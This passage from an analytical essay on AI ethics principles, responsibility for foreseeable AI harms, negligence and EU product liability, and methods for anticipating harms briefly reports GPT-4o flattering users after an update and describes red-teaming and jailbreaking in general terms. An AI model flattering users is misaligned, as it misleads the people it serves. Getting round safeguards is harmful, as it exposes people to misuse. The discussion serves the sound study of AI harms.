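The revision kept the same five subjects but changed the details, partly in response to AI that generates text and images. The text now covers misinformation amplified by AI and calls for safeguards against intentional or unintentional misuse. It also says that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and explicitly mentions environmental sustainability. Most of these additions addressed problems that had become more obvious since 2019, and they fitted under the OECD's existing principles. Microsoft similarly rebuilt its standard but kept its six principles.

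Google made a more drastic change. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a critical account by an American privacy organisation, traces the company's 2018 principles to the outcry over Project Maven, a contract under which Google helped the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that Google had ruled out AI that was "likely to cause harm", as well as tools for weapons or surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that Google dropped these promises on 4 February 2025, two weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The new text commits the company to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms".

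OpenAI made a smaller change in January 2024, when it removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies but kept its ban on developing weapons.

AI weapons could still cause harm in 2025, when Google dropped its 2018 promise not to help build them. Google defended the change by arguing that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. In effect, it claimed that staying out would have worse results than taking part. That argument may be wrong, but it is the right kind of argument if only outcomes justify a principle. If the promise expressed a duty, competition does not excuse breaking it. A company can easily abandon a principle that rests on outcomes alone, because it can revise its own estimate of those outcomes.

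### Lists from cases and lists from analysis

Google's promise about weapons came from one controversy. Clarke (2020), an Australian consultant and academic, aimed instead for a complete list in *Principles for Responsible AI*. Clarke collected 30 documents from companies, governments and other organisations, extracted their principles and merged them into 50. Almost all the documents contained fewer than half of the 50. The most complete, from the European Commission, contained 74%. The list includes principles that no famous failure would readily suggest, such as not making a service conditional on accepting AI.

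Although Clarke's list is more systematic than a reaction to a scandal, he did not derive it from an analysis of harms. If none of the 30 documents covered a problem, merging them could not add it. His introduction comes closer to analysis, as it names five aspects of AI that justify public concern:

- Machines may have so much autonomy that people lose control of them.
- The data may be inaccurate or irrelevant.
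- The method of drawing conclusions may not suit the purpose.
- Nobody may be able to explain the result.
- The organisations involved may not take responsibility.

These follow from how people build and use AI, so they apply even to a system that has never failed. At Amazon, they would have prompted someone to ask whether résumés mostly from men were suitable data. However, such a list does not show which problems are common or serious, and people still need cases to judge that.

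Clarke wants developers to use his principles together with an impact assessment that examines risks from the viewpoint of each affected group. He argues that an ordinary risk assessment counts harm to other people only when it may also harm the organisation. An ordinary assessment of Amazon's tool would have covered the cost of bad hires and perhaps of bad publicity, but not what rejected applicants lost.

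### Wrongs that harm nobody

Suppose a company copies a woman's private letters without her consent, trains a model on them and then deletes the copies. The model never repeats anything from the letters, and she never finds out. She is no worse off, but most people would say the company wronged her. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives the similar example of a stranger who enters your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own sheets and leaves no trace. If such acts are wrong, harm cannot be the whole basis for principles about privacy and consent.

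Medicine also had to recognise duties beyond preventing harm. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) recounts that the American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, stressed a paternalistic duty to maximise benefit and minimise harm. The profession later gave more weight to other duties, especially respect for patients' autonomy. A doctor who hides a diagnosis may spare the patient distress, but still takes away the patient's chance to decide what to do. Similarly, the OECD wants people to know when they are dealing with AI. Someone who gets good advice from a chatbot and believes it came from a person has suffered no loss, but still has a reason to complain.

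One reply is that harm includes damage to rights as well as interests, as in the OECD's definition of an incident. On this view, the company harmed the woman because it violated her right to control her letters. But nobody can recognise this harm without first accepting the right, so it is the right that justifies the principle. Another reply is that companies which ignore consent will sooner or later hurt someone, for instance by leaking what they took. This is a good reason for a rule, but it does not explain what this woman has to complain about.

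The first premise is therefore true only if "bad outcomes" include violations of rights, and in that form it no longer makes outcomes the ultimate basis of every principle. The case for foresight still largely holds, because people can anticipate violations as well as injuries, and often more easily. Before training a model, a company can ask whose data it will use and whether those people agreed, which is far easier than predicting what the model will do.

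### Whether principles are too general

Mittelstadt's main criticism is that principles such as fairness and dignity are too vague to guide action. People who sincerely endorse the same principle can disagree about what it means, as the two tests for the recruiting tool illustrate. He argues that nobody can deduce a requirement from a principle alone, because the requirement also depends on the technology, the situation and local norms. Each step from principle to requirement therefore needs its own justification, even when people broadly agree on the principle. Some of that agreement may also be only verbal. *From What to How* (2019) compares five leading sets of principles and calls the consensus fragile because of gaps between the sets and differences in their terms.

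There is also no accepted ranking of principles for cases where they conflict. Jobin and colleagues point out that larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but collecting them can conflict with giving people control over their own data. Clarke illustrates a conflict within his 50 principles with an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot cannot both do its job and avoid all physical harm, because pulling its owner out of the path of a tractor knocks her breathless.

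Medicine works with principles that are just as vague, but according to Mittelstadt, doctors seldom reason directly from them. They rely on institutional policies and precedents that ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies have tested over many years. He thinks AI development lacks the conditions that make this possible, including a common aim like the patient's health, a long professional history, proven methods and strong accountability. Since he wrote, the EU's AI Act has created some legal duties, but it has not turned AI development into a profession.

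Well-documented harms could partly fill the role that precedents play in medicine. To check a recruiting tool for bias, for example, an employer must know which applicants are women, but some applicants may not want to disclose their sex. The privacy concern is partly that recruiters might misuse the information, and the fairness concern is that nobody will notice discrimination. The employer can partly address both by keeping the information in a separate file that only auditors can open. When describing the harms does not lead to a solution like this, someone must still decide which harm matters more, and Mittelstadt is right that no list of principles settles that.

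### Whether the reasoning is circular

The two paths together can look circular, because people use harms to justify principles and then use those principles to decide what counts as a harm. For example, someone might argue that discrimination is harmful because it is unfair, and that fairness matters because it prevents discrimination.

Many philosophers accept this kind of circularity, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. People compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases, and revise whichever seems less convincing until the two fit. Jobin and colleagues used the same method to check their categories against the documents. People can learn from the process as long as a case can force them to change a principle.

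Specific harms have led to ethical principles. Mittelstadt describes how the Nazis' experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and how the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, helped to prompt the Belmont Report on research ethics. Harm can also show that an existing principle is inadequate. An American health-care algorithm that predicted cost satisfied one common idea of fairness because it ignored race, but it still harmed Black patients.

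A company reasons in a circle if it searches only for failures of its own principles and then treats the resulting list as proof that the principles cover everything. It needs information from people who do not share its assumptions, such as people its system has judged. In hiring, this information was hard to get. Applicants often did not know that software had scored them, and when Dastin's report appeared in 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union was challenging a law that it feared could make it a crime for researchers to test hiring websites for discrimination. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that the law did not make such tests a crime.

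## Responsibility for harms that have not yet happened

When a hiring tool rejects a qualified woman because of her sex, the employer may say that nobody intended it or knew it would happen. The second premise of the argument for foresight is that people who make or use AI are responsible for harms they could have foreseen as well as those they intended. If so, that defence often fails, and it matters what the employer did to check for such discrimination before anyone was rejected.

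### Looking back and looking ahead

Someone who asks who was responsible for a train crash wants to know who was at fault, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a retrospective, or backward-looking, question. A parent's responsibility for a child is forward-looking. It is a duty to care for the child, even if nothing has gone wrong.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel defines forward-looking responsibility as an obligation to someone to see to it that something happens. The maker of a hospital's software, for instance, may have an obligation to patients to make sure it does not overlook the sickest of them. Backward-looking responsibility means that others can appropriately hold someone responsible for what has already happened. It includes accountability (having to explain), blameworthiness (deserving criticism) and liability (having to pay). A company may have to explain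 an accident and pay for it without deserving blame.

According to van de Poel, it is reasonable to hold people accountable for a harm if they were capable of acting responsibly, helped to cause it and did something wrong. They are to blame only if they also had no good excuse, such as ignorance or coercion.

People can have a forward-looking responsibility to prevent harm even if they have done nothing to cause it. Someone who sees a stranger collapse in the street has a duty to help because they are there and able to. Similarly, a duty to prevent harm from AI falls on people who know how to prevent it, are well placed to act and have some influence over the outcome. Developers usually meet these conditions before a release, when they know the system better than anyone else and can still change it. A hospital that buys the system may also meet them if it can check the system's results against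 its own patients' records.

People who neglect a forward-looking duty can become accountable for what follows. A supervisor who was supposed to prevent an accident and did not supervise may be held accountable even though someone else made the fatal mistake. The same applies to a company that had a duty to look for harm and did not.

### When ignorance is no excuse

Philosophers usually think that people deserve blame only if they had enough control over what they did and knew enough about it. According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), part of this knowledge condition is that the person "could have reasonably foreseen the consequences". Alvarez and Littlejohn's *When Ignorance is No Excuse* gives a simple example of a good excuse, in which you put sugar in someone's tea without knowing that it contained arsenic.

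Ignorance can also be a person's own fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a hypothetical case in which John, who works at a fitness centre, presses a button he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill, and the woman standing on it falls and breaks her arm. If John had thrown away the instruction booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say his ignorance does not fully excuse him. The published research on unequal access to care was something like that warning sign for the makers of the American health-care algorithm.

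These judgements about ignorance lead to a duty to anticipate:

1. Ignorance excuses a harm only if the person is not to blame for being ignorant.
2. People are to blame for their ignorance if they could have taken reasonable steps to find out and did not.
3. So people whose actions may harm others can later plead ignorance only if they take reasonable steps to find out beforehand.
4. Taking reasonable steps to find out what might go wrong is anticipation.

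The second step of the argument already assumes a duty to inquire, because failing to find out is blameworthy only if the person ought to have tried. That duty must rest on something else, most plausibly the fact that the person is about to put others at risk. But the argument does show that anyone who accepts the ordinary view of John and the booklet already accepts a duty to anticipate.

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen reject the ordinary view. They argue that John is to blame for not reading the booklet only if he knew at the time that he ought to read it. If he did not know that either, blaming him requires an earlier occasion when he knowingly did wrong, and often there is none. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) calls this position volitionism. If it is right, a developer who never thought of testing for bias would usually be blameless.

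William FitzPatrick replies that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from their own arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity, even if they never noticed these faults. Neil Levy objects that arrogant people see no reason to change, so nobody can reasonably expect them to. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy argues that the volitionists take too narrow a view of control. On accounts like his, people can be to blame for something they failed to notice if they had the ability and opportunity to notice it.

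Alexander Guerrero's reply is more useful for AI. He argues that people who are unsure whether an action is wrong can be to blame for going ahead, even if their uncertainty is not their fault. AI companies usually know enough to be unsure. OpenAI, for example, says that it cannot predict every problem with its models, so it knows that each release puts other people's interests at some risk. Besides, the volitionists' argument concerns only blame. Developers could have a duty to test their next system even if nobody deserved blame for failing to test the last one.

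### Hans Jonas and the weight of bad forecasts

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued for a stronger duty in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He thought earlier ethics dealt mainly with actions whose effects were close at hand, whereas modern technology can change living conditions for people far in the future. He concluded that people have a duty to know what technology will do, even though their ability to predict always lags behind their power to act.

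Jonas concluded that people must deliberately imagine the distant effects of technology and let themselves fear them, even though those effects will fall on others. He thought people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one when forecasts conflict and the stakes are high enough, partly because large technological projects leave less time to correct mistakes than nature's small steps do. He also argued that people can live without most improvements, but humanity cannot recover from its own destruction, and that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone else's existence.

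Jonas's rule is hard to apply when there are bad forecasts on both sides. Google defended dropping its promise about AI weapons by pointing to the danger that democracies would fall behind. Someone who follows Jonas must still decide which of the two frightening forecasts to believe. Jonas also meant the rule for threats to humanity's existence, or to what makes a life human, so it does not help an employer decide whether to use a hiring tool. For most AI systems, the relevant duty is the one that follows from culpable ignorance. Jonas adds that in extreme cases a lack of proof is no reason to stop thinking about a danger. Whether to restrict the technology is a separate question about precaution.

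### Moral luck and the plea that nobody could have known

Van de Poel and Sand point out that some risks of new technology cannot be known in advance, and that it seems unfair to hold people responsible for things beyond their control. Developers can therefore argue that unpredictability excuses them.

Bernard Williams's idea of moral luck counts against this excuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), moral luck occurs when others correctly judge a person for something that depends significantly on factors beyond the person's control. Williams imagined a painter, loosely modelled on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art without knowing whether he has the talent. Williams thought only success could justify the choice, so luck partly decides whether the painter was right.

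Thomas Nagel developed the idea in a companion paper. In a standard example, two normally careful drivers forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in front of the car. Most people blame that driver far more, although both were equally careless.

Two companies might skip the same safety test, and only one of their models might go on to hurt someone. Philosophers disagree about whether that company deserves more blame, but whichever view is right, both companies should have run the test. A governance system that acts only after harm will punish the company whose model hurt someone and leave the other free to skip the test again.

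Ignorance is a stronger excuse when no test would have revealed the danger. Grunwald (2011), in *Responsible Innovation*, argues that people's responsibility depends on the quality of the knowledge available to them. They may know what will happen, or how likely it is, or only that it is possible. For example, a developer in 2024 had no duty to prevent the effect of training a model on insecure code, because that effect was still unknown. But the developer did know that training sometimes has strange results, which was a reason to test a retrained model widely and be ready to withdraw it.

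*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns against letting developers claim that they can accurately predict the benefits of AI while their lawyers argue that its harms are unpredictable. The comparison is a little unfair, because it is easier to predict that a model will often be useful than how it will occasionally fail. Still, a company that tells investors how its product will change medicine must have thought about how doctors and patients will use it, and can hardly claim that it could not have considered how they might misuse it.

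### Responsible innovation and the SPICE balloon

The duties discussed so far fall mostly on individuals or companies. In 2013 three British researchers tried to turn them into a way of running research. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, in *Developing a framework of responsible innovation*, define responsible innovation as "taking care of the future", which people do by sharing responsibility today for how research and new technology develop. Their framework has four dimensions:

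- **Anticipation:** researchers ask "what if?" questions about what their work could lead to.
- **Reflexivity:** they examine their own assumptions and the limits of what they know, and remember that others may see the problem differently.
- **Inclusion:** they bring in members of the public and others with a stake in the work.
- **Responsiveness:** they change direction when they learn something that calls for it.

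Stilgoe and colleagues distinguish anticipation from prediction, which aims to identify the future that will happen and may narrow attention to it. People who anticipate accept that science and society influence each other in complicated ways, and consider several futures to be better prepared for any of them. Anticipation also requires responsiveness, since there is little point in imagining a bad result if nobody can change the project.

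They developed the framework partly through work with Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), a British project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. SPICE researchers were studying whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The researchers planned to fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up to it through a hose. The water would have done no harm, and the engineers wanted to learn how a hose some twenty times as long would behave. But critics saw the test as a first step towards a technology that could affect the global climate.

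The public bodies that funded SPICE would not release the money for the test until an independent panel had reviewed it. The researchers had to satisfy the panel on five points:

1. They had identified and managed the risks, and the remaining risks were acceptable.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
3. They had a plan for explaining the project clearly.
4. They had described possible future applications and effects, and would keep these under review.
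5. They had ways of finding out what the public and other interested groups thought.

The panel met in June 2011. It was satisfied about safety and regulation but asked for more work on the other three points, and the funders postponed the test. In May 2012 the project's leaders cancelled the test, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and concern about a patent application that people connected with the project had filed for similar technology.

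An ordinary safety review would probably have approved the balloon, but the panel also asked where the research might lead, and so delayed it. The patent and the lack of rules also contributed to the cancellation. SPICE is weak evidence that the framework works in general, because the framework's creators helped to develop it there and the funders could withhold money until the team complied, which is a check that a company paying for its own research does not face.

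The framework has influenced guidance on AI. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, recommends a version called CARE and Act, in which teams consider the context, anticipate impacts, reflect on their purposes, engage with the people affected, and act responsibly. A civil servant who follows it will think about the right subjects but won't learn how much thinking is enough, a question courts have had to answer.

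### How much care the law of negligence requires

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must generally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm of the kind the duty covers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that courts are likely to hold AI developers to a higher standard than ordinary users because developers are experts.

The best-known rule for deciding what care requires comes from an American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. The attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have called for help in time to save the cargo. Judge Learned Hand wrote that whether the owner was careless depended on three quantities: the burden of the precaution (*B*), the probability of the accident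 (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). The owner owes the precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that advises people on their medicines. There is a 5% chance that the chatbot has a fault that will cause injuries costing $4 million, so the expected loss is 0.05 × $4 million, or $200,000. Under the formula, the company ought to install a filter that would prevent the injuries for $150,000, but it need not install one that costs $300,000.

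The formula also applies to testing for a fault. Suppose the filter costs $300,000, but for $60,000 the company can run a test that detects the fault, if there is one, 80% of the time. It would then buy the filter only if the test found the fault. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, and the company would then avoid a $4 million loss by spending $300,000. The expected saving is therefore 0.04 × $3.7 million, or $148,000, which is well above the price of the test. So the company has a duty to run the test, even though it has no duty to install the filter without testing first.

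Courts rarely have figures like these and usually treat the formula as a guide to what matters. It has two weaknesses when applied to AI. When *P* is unknown, as it often is with a new system, the company can choose a low figure. If it assumes a 1% chance of a fault, the expected saving from the test falls to $29,600, and the formula no longer requires the test. The formula also adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a small saving for each of a million customers can outweigh a grave injury to one person. People who think the injured person has a right to safety will not accept the formula as a complete account of the company's duty.

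Whether a court finds a harm foreseeable can also depend on who presents the evidence. In 1951 oil leaked from a ship, the *Wagon Mound*, into Sydney Harbour, and sparks from welding at a wharf set it alight. The wharf's owners lost their claim in 1961 because the court accepted that the ship's crew could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. In 1966 the owners of two other ships damaged in the same fire won. The evidence in their case showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of fire, and that stopping the leak would have cost nothing. The wharf's owners could not easily argue that the fire was foreseeable, because then their own workers should not have been welding.

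### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under European law, people injured by a product must prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but they need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a directive from 1985, explicitly covers software, including AI. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

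One of the defences, which lawyers call the development risk defence, reintroduces foreseeability. A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge then accessible, not what the company itself knew, so a company cannot rely on its engineers' failure to read the research.

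The word "accessible" still limits what a manufacturer is expected to know. In a 1997 case about the old directive, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery only in Chinese in a local journal. He thought it would be unrealistic to expect a European manufacturer to know about it. The example is weaker now that software can translate the article in seconds.

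The new directive is stricter about timing. The state of knowledge matters both when the product goes on the market and for as long as the manufacturer controls it, which includes being able to supply software updates. A company that sells a chatbot before researchers discover a type of defect may therefore lose the defence if it can still update the chatbot after the discovery and does nothing.

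The defence is not available everywhere. EU countries may keep existing laws that make companies liable even for undiscoverable defects, and may introduce new ones for specific categories of products if this serves the public interest and is proportionate. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence entirely.

The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised damage to mental health), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A woman who loses a job because of a biased hiring tool cannot claim under it, even if the tool's maker could easily have discovered the bias.

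### Whether the duty has a limit

*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) limits the duty to anticipate harm to outcomes that are "reasonably foreseeable". Without a limit, the duty could seem endless, because almost anything could lead to harm eventually. If an inventor had built a machine that kills someone whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, you would not be to blame for a death, because you had no reason to suspect it. But if you throw a rock at someone's head, you are still to blame if it hits them, even if you refused to think about where it would land.

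Trusilo and Danks think that developers of almost any civilian AI can foresee that someone will use it in a conflict. Their example is a battlefield assistant demonstrated by Palantir, an American software company, and built on a freely available language model from the research group EleutherAI. There is no evidence that EleutherAI designed the model for war. Trusilo and Danks are probably right that such uses are foreseeable in general, but a developer who knows only that someone may use a model in a war has little idea what to change.

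Philosophers disagree about how specific foresight must be. Some would blame John for the broken arm only if he had expected that injury, while others think it is enough that he expected someone to get hurt. The detail that a duty to anticipate requires should depend on what the developer can do with it. A general expectation of military use may justify the measures that Trusilo and Danks propose, such as having people from different backgrounds test what a model can do, marking its weights so that others can trace it, and monitoring its use in conflicts. That expectation does not justify blaming EleutherAI for every decision a commander makes with the help of its model.

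Under the Hand formula, a company's duty to look for possible harms ends when further searching would cost more than the harm it could be expected to prevent. That point is hard to identify when nobody can estimate the probability of harm. Doctors face the same difficulty when deciding whether to order another scan, and they still have a duty to investigate.

### When many people contribute

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. Because many people contribute to an organisation's decisions, it may be reasonable to hold the group responsible when something goes wrong, even if no member meets the conditions for individual responsibility. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users may be an example, because it combined several changes, and the people who made any one of them may have had no reason to expect the result.

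This is a serious problem for assigning blame after a harm, but less so for duties before it, because an organisation can assign those in advance. It can make one person responsible for testing all the changes together and give that person the power to stop a release. If nobody has this job, the managers who could have created it are accountable. The person in charge still has to use that power, which nobody at OpenAI did when testers had doubts about the update.

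Responsibility for anticipating harm is hard to divide between organisations. A model's developer may expect the company building an app with the model to test for harm, while that company assumes the developer has already done so. Some philosophers suggest treating AI experts as a profession, whose members together know far more about side effects than any one programmer could. But AI development still lacks most of what makes medicine a profession, such as licensing. Without a way to discipline AI experts, a professional body could not easily make them share what they know.

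The law can make it easier to assign responsibility among several companies without deciding which was most at fault. Under the new Product Liability Directive, when two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can then dispute how to divide the compensation among themselves. This gives each company a reason to ask what the others have tested. The rule doesn't help when no company is liable, as when ten employers all use the same hiring program carefully and all reject the same person, who then can't find work.

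*The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers a related defence, in which a developer blames a user for "jailbreaking" a model, or tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. The paper would allow this defence only when the attack was sophisticated. Otherwise a developer could build weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them.

### The penalty for writing a harm down

A company that records a harm it foresees creates evidence that an injured person can later use against it. In 1973 Ford sent American regulators an analysis of a proposed rule on fuel leaks when cars roll over. Ford estimated that the changes would cost $137 million, at $11 a vehicle, and would prevent harm worth $49.5 million, with each death valued at $200,000. This was much the same calculation as Judge Learned Hand's test for negligence. The analysis covered the whole industry's vehicles, but the public came to associate it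 with fires in one model, the Ford Pinto, and it became a symbol of corporate callousness.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi found in experiments that mock jurors tended to punish a company more severely if it had carefully weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. If real juries do the same, lawyers may advise companies not to investigate risks at all.

A duty to anticipate harm could make companies less willing to look for it, and this is the strongest practical objection to such a duty. How strong it is depends on the legal standard. Ignorance can protect a company where liability depends on what it actually knew, but not under the development risk defence, which depends on what anyone could have discovered. American courts also treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very likely and deliberately avoided confirming it, though this rule does not cover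 a company that never looked into the question.

*Operational Agency* (2026) goes further, arguing that developers should not be able to claim ignorance of risks that appear in their own system's logs or training data. This is reasonable for logs if the developer had the time and means to review them, but it is too broad for training data. A large language model learns from text about nearly every danger people have described, so its developer would count as knowing about all of them and would gain nothing by investigating any particular one.

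Courts can also discourage companies from withholding evidence. Under the new directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. But a company cannot disclose a study it never carried out, so the rule works best alongside a duty to carry out the study.

Aviation offers another solution. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator will usually not impose a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. A similar rule for AI could protect companies that promptly report a hazard and act on it, while leaving them fully liable if they record a hazard and then ignore it.

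## Methods for identifying harms in advance

The third premise of the argument for foresight is that people can identify enough of AI's harms before they happen. Their success depends partly on how they search. A team that just asks what could go wrong will tend to think of harms it has recently read about. Engineers, social scientists and insurers have developed more systematic methods, and each method reveals different kinds of harm.

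Suppose a government office plans to put a chatbot on its website to tell people which welfare benefits they can claim. The chatbot combines a language model with a database of benefit rules. It refers difficult cases to human advisers, who answer by telephone. People have one month to appeal if the office refuses their claim.

### Lists of harms

A taxonomy of harms is a list sorted into categories. The team takes each category in turn and asks how the system could cause that kind of harm. In *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, listed 21 risks in six groups:

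- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from the way people interact with the system, such as trusting a chatbot too much because it seems human
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

Some of these were risks that people had already observed in language models. The researchers expected others because of experience with older technologies.

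With this list, the team would probably ask whether the chatbot gives worse advice to people who write poor English. But they would still need to get from each category to a specific risk. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a tool that uses the same six groups to prompt a language model for risks. Its instructions include "Creates bias in the system" as an example of a bad answer and "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as an example of a good one, which an engineer could test for.

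Renee Shelby and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 pieces of computing research to build a taxonomy of five types of harm, which also covers systems without language models. People may lose opportunities or money, get worse service because of who they are, lose privacy or control, or suffer from stereotypes, and society as a whole may become more unequal or damage its environment. Worse service includes extra work for the user, which might lead the team to think of claimants who have to rephrase the same question five times.

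No single list of AI risks is complete. The *AI Risk Repository* (2024), led by Peter Slattery at MIT, collected 777 risks from 43 earlier taxonomies and sorted them into 23 subjects. The average taxonomy covered only 34% of the subjects, and none covered all of them. The repository has since grown to more than 1,600 risks, far too many for a team to discuss in a meeting.

### Analysing a system as engineers do

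Many industries use failure mode and effects analysis, which the American military introduced in the late 1940s. Engineers divide a system into parts and ask how each part could fail and what would follow. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect before it does damage. They multiply the three scores and address the failures with the highest products first.

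If staff forget to update the welfare chatbot's database when the rules change, the chatbot might wrongly tell a woman that she cannot claim. The team might give this failure 8 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 6 for detection, so its risk priority number is 8 × 4 × 6 = 192. A fault that cuts off answers halfway is less serious but more common. With scores of 4, 8 and 6, it also gets 192.

The equal numbers are misleading because the scores are ranks, not amounts. Suppose an occurrence score of 4 means one conversation in 1,000, and a score of 8 means one in 20. The outdated database costs the woman $3,000, while a cut-off answer costs someone $3 worth of time to repeat the question. On average, the outdated database then costs claimants $3 per conversation, and the cut-off answers cost them 15 cents. If the cut-off answers became slightly more common and their score rose from 8 to 9, the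 engineers would fix them first. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the multiplication in their joint handbook with a table that gives priority to severity.

A deeper problem is that the method begins with parts that fail, and accidents can happen when every part works as its designers intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis to deal with such accidents. It has four steps:

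1. The team decides which losses to prevent. For the chatbot, one is that people lose money to which they are entitled.
2. It draws a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. The office's managers decide how many advisers to employ, the chatbot directs claimants, and complaints show the managers where things go wrong.
3. It asks how each action could be unsafe. The chatbot might fail to refer someone to an adviser, refer someone who should appeal at once, make the referral too late, or stop helping too soon.
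4. It works out why each of these could happen.

At the fourth step, the team might realise that the chatbot has no information about how long people wait for an adviser. If managers employ fewer advisers because the chatbot now handles most questions, the wait could grow to six weeks. Someone whom the chatbot correctly refers to an adviser would then miss the deadline for an appeal, even though nothing had malfunctioned.

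The table shows what a typical team might notice with each method.

| Harm to a claimant | With a taxonomy | With failure mode and effects analysis | With system-theoretic process analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets worse advice because she writes poor English | Yes, under discrimination | Probably not, because the chatbot works for most people | Perhaps, if the team asks what the chatbot cannot tell about its users |
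| The chatbot wrongly tells her that she cannot claim, because the database is out of date | The wrong advice, but not its cause | Yes | Yes |
| She misses the deadline while waiting for an adviser | Probably not | No, because no part fails | Yes |
| She does not ask how living with a partner affects her benefits, because she fears the office will use the question against her | Perhaps, under privacy | No | Probably not |

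These are judgements about an invented case, and an imaginative team could do better with any of the methods. In their 2018 handbook, Leveson and John Thomas report that in comparisons on real systems, system-theoretic process analysis found every cause of accidents that older methods found, and many more. But they have a stake in the method, and a longer list of causes takes longer to check.

### Asking other people

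Someone who has lived on benefits would probably know why a claimant might not mention a partner. Tzu-Sheng Kuo and colleagues (2023) showed how developers can gather such knowledge. They studied an American county's system for deciding who gets scarce housing, and used comic strips to explain each stage of its design to county workers, staff of local services and homeless people. The participants did not need to understand AI to criticise the system's purpose, its data and the county's use of it. However, they already had experience of a working system, and it is harder to comment on one that does not exist yet.

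In *ECHO* (2025), Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali tried to collect opinions about a system's harms before the system exists. They wrote 40 short scenarios about diagnosing disease and hiring staff. Each described one of five kinds of bias from the point of view of one of four parties, such as a patient or a developer. After a one-hour lecture, 251 students each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms from a list based on Shelby's taxonomy. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions.

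Many of the answers were unsurprising. For example, when a diagnostic system was too simple to work well for everyone, 80% of the answers for patients included damage to health. But in the scenario where a hospital used a diagnostic system in a way its designers had not intended, 42% chose alienation for the patient, a harm that a developer thinking only about accuracy might not have considered.

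Tantalaki and colleagues call their method participatory, but the participants were mostly computer science students, not patients or job applicants. They chose harms from a fixed list, so they could not add their own. The researchers tested eight combinations of subject and party to see whether different biases led to different answers. Only one difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold. Four more were significant only because the researchers accepted a 10% chance of a false positive in each test, a rate that would produce nearly one false positive on average across eight tests. The study also measured only what students thought plausible, so it does not show which harms occur.

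### Attacking the system before release

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers might ask the welfare chatbot how to hide savings from the office, or impersonate a neighbour to get her details. This method needs a working system, so it comes later than the others, but it alone can show that a danger is real, for example when the chatbot gives out the neighbour's details.

Developers can automate some of this work. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and found tens of thousands of offensive replies. A separate program identified those replies, so the researchers had to decide beforehand what kind of reply to look for. Adversarial testing also reveals little about harms that build up outside the conversation. Testers questioning the welfare chatbot, for example, would not learn that the wait for an adviser will be six weeks next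 year.

### Writing and pricing disasters

Some possible disasters are too large to test and have no precedent, but people can still write detailed scenarios of how they might unfold. The American government also asks insurers to price such scenarios. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it set up a programme to share the cost of very large terrorist attacks with insurers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) explains how the Treasury has collected cost estimates for hypothetical attacks since 2016.

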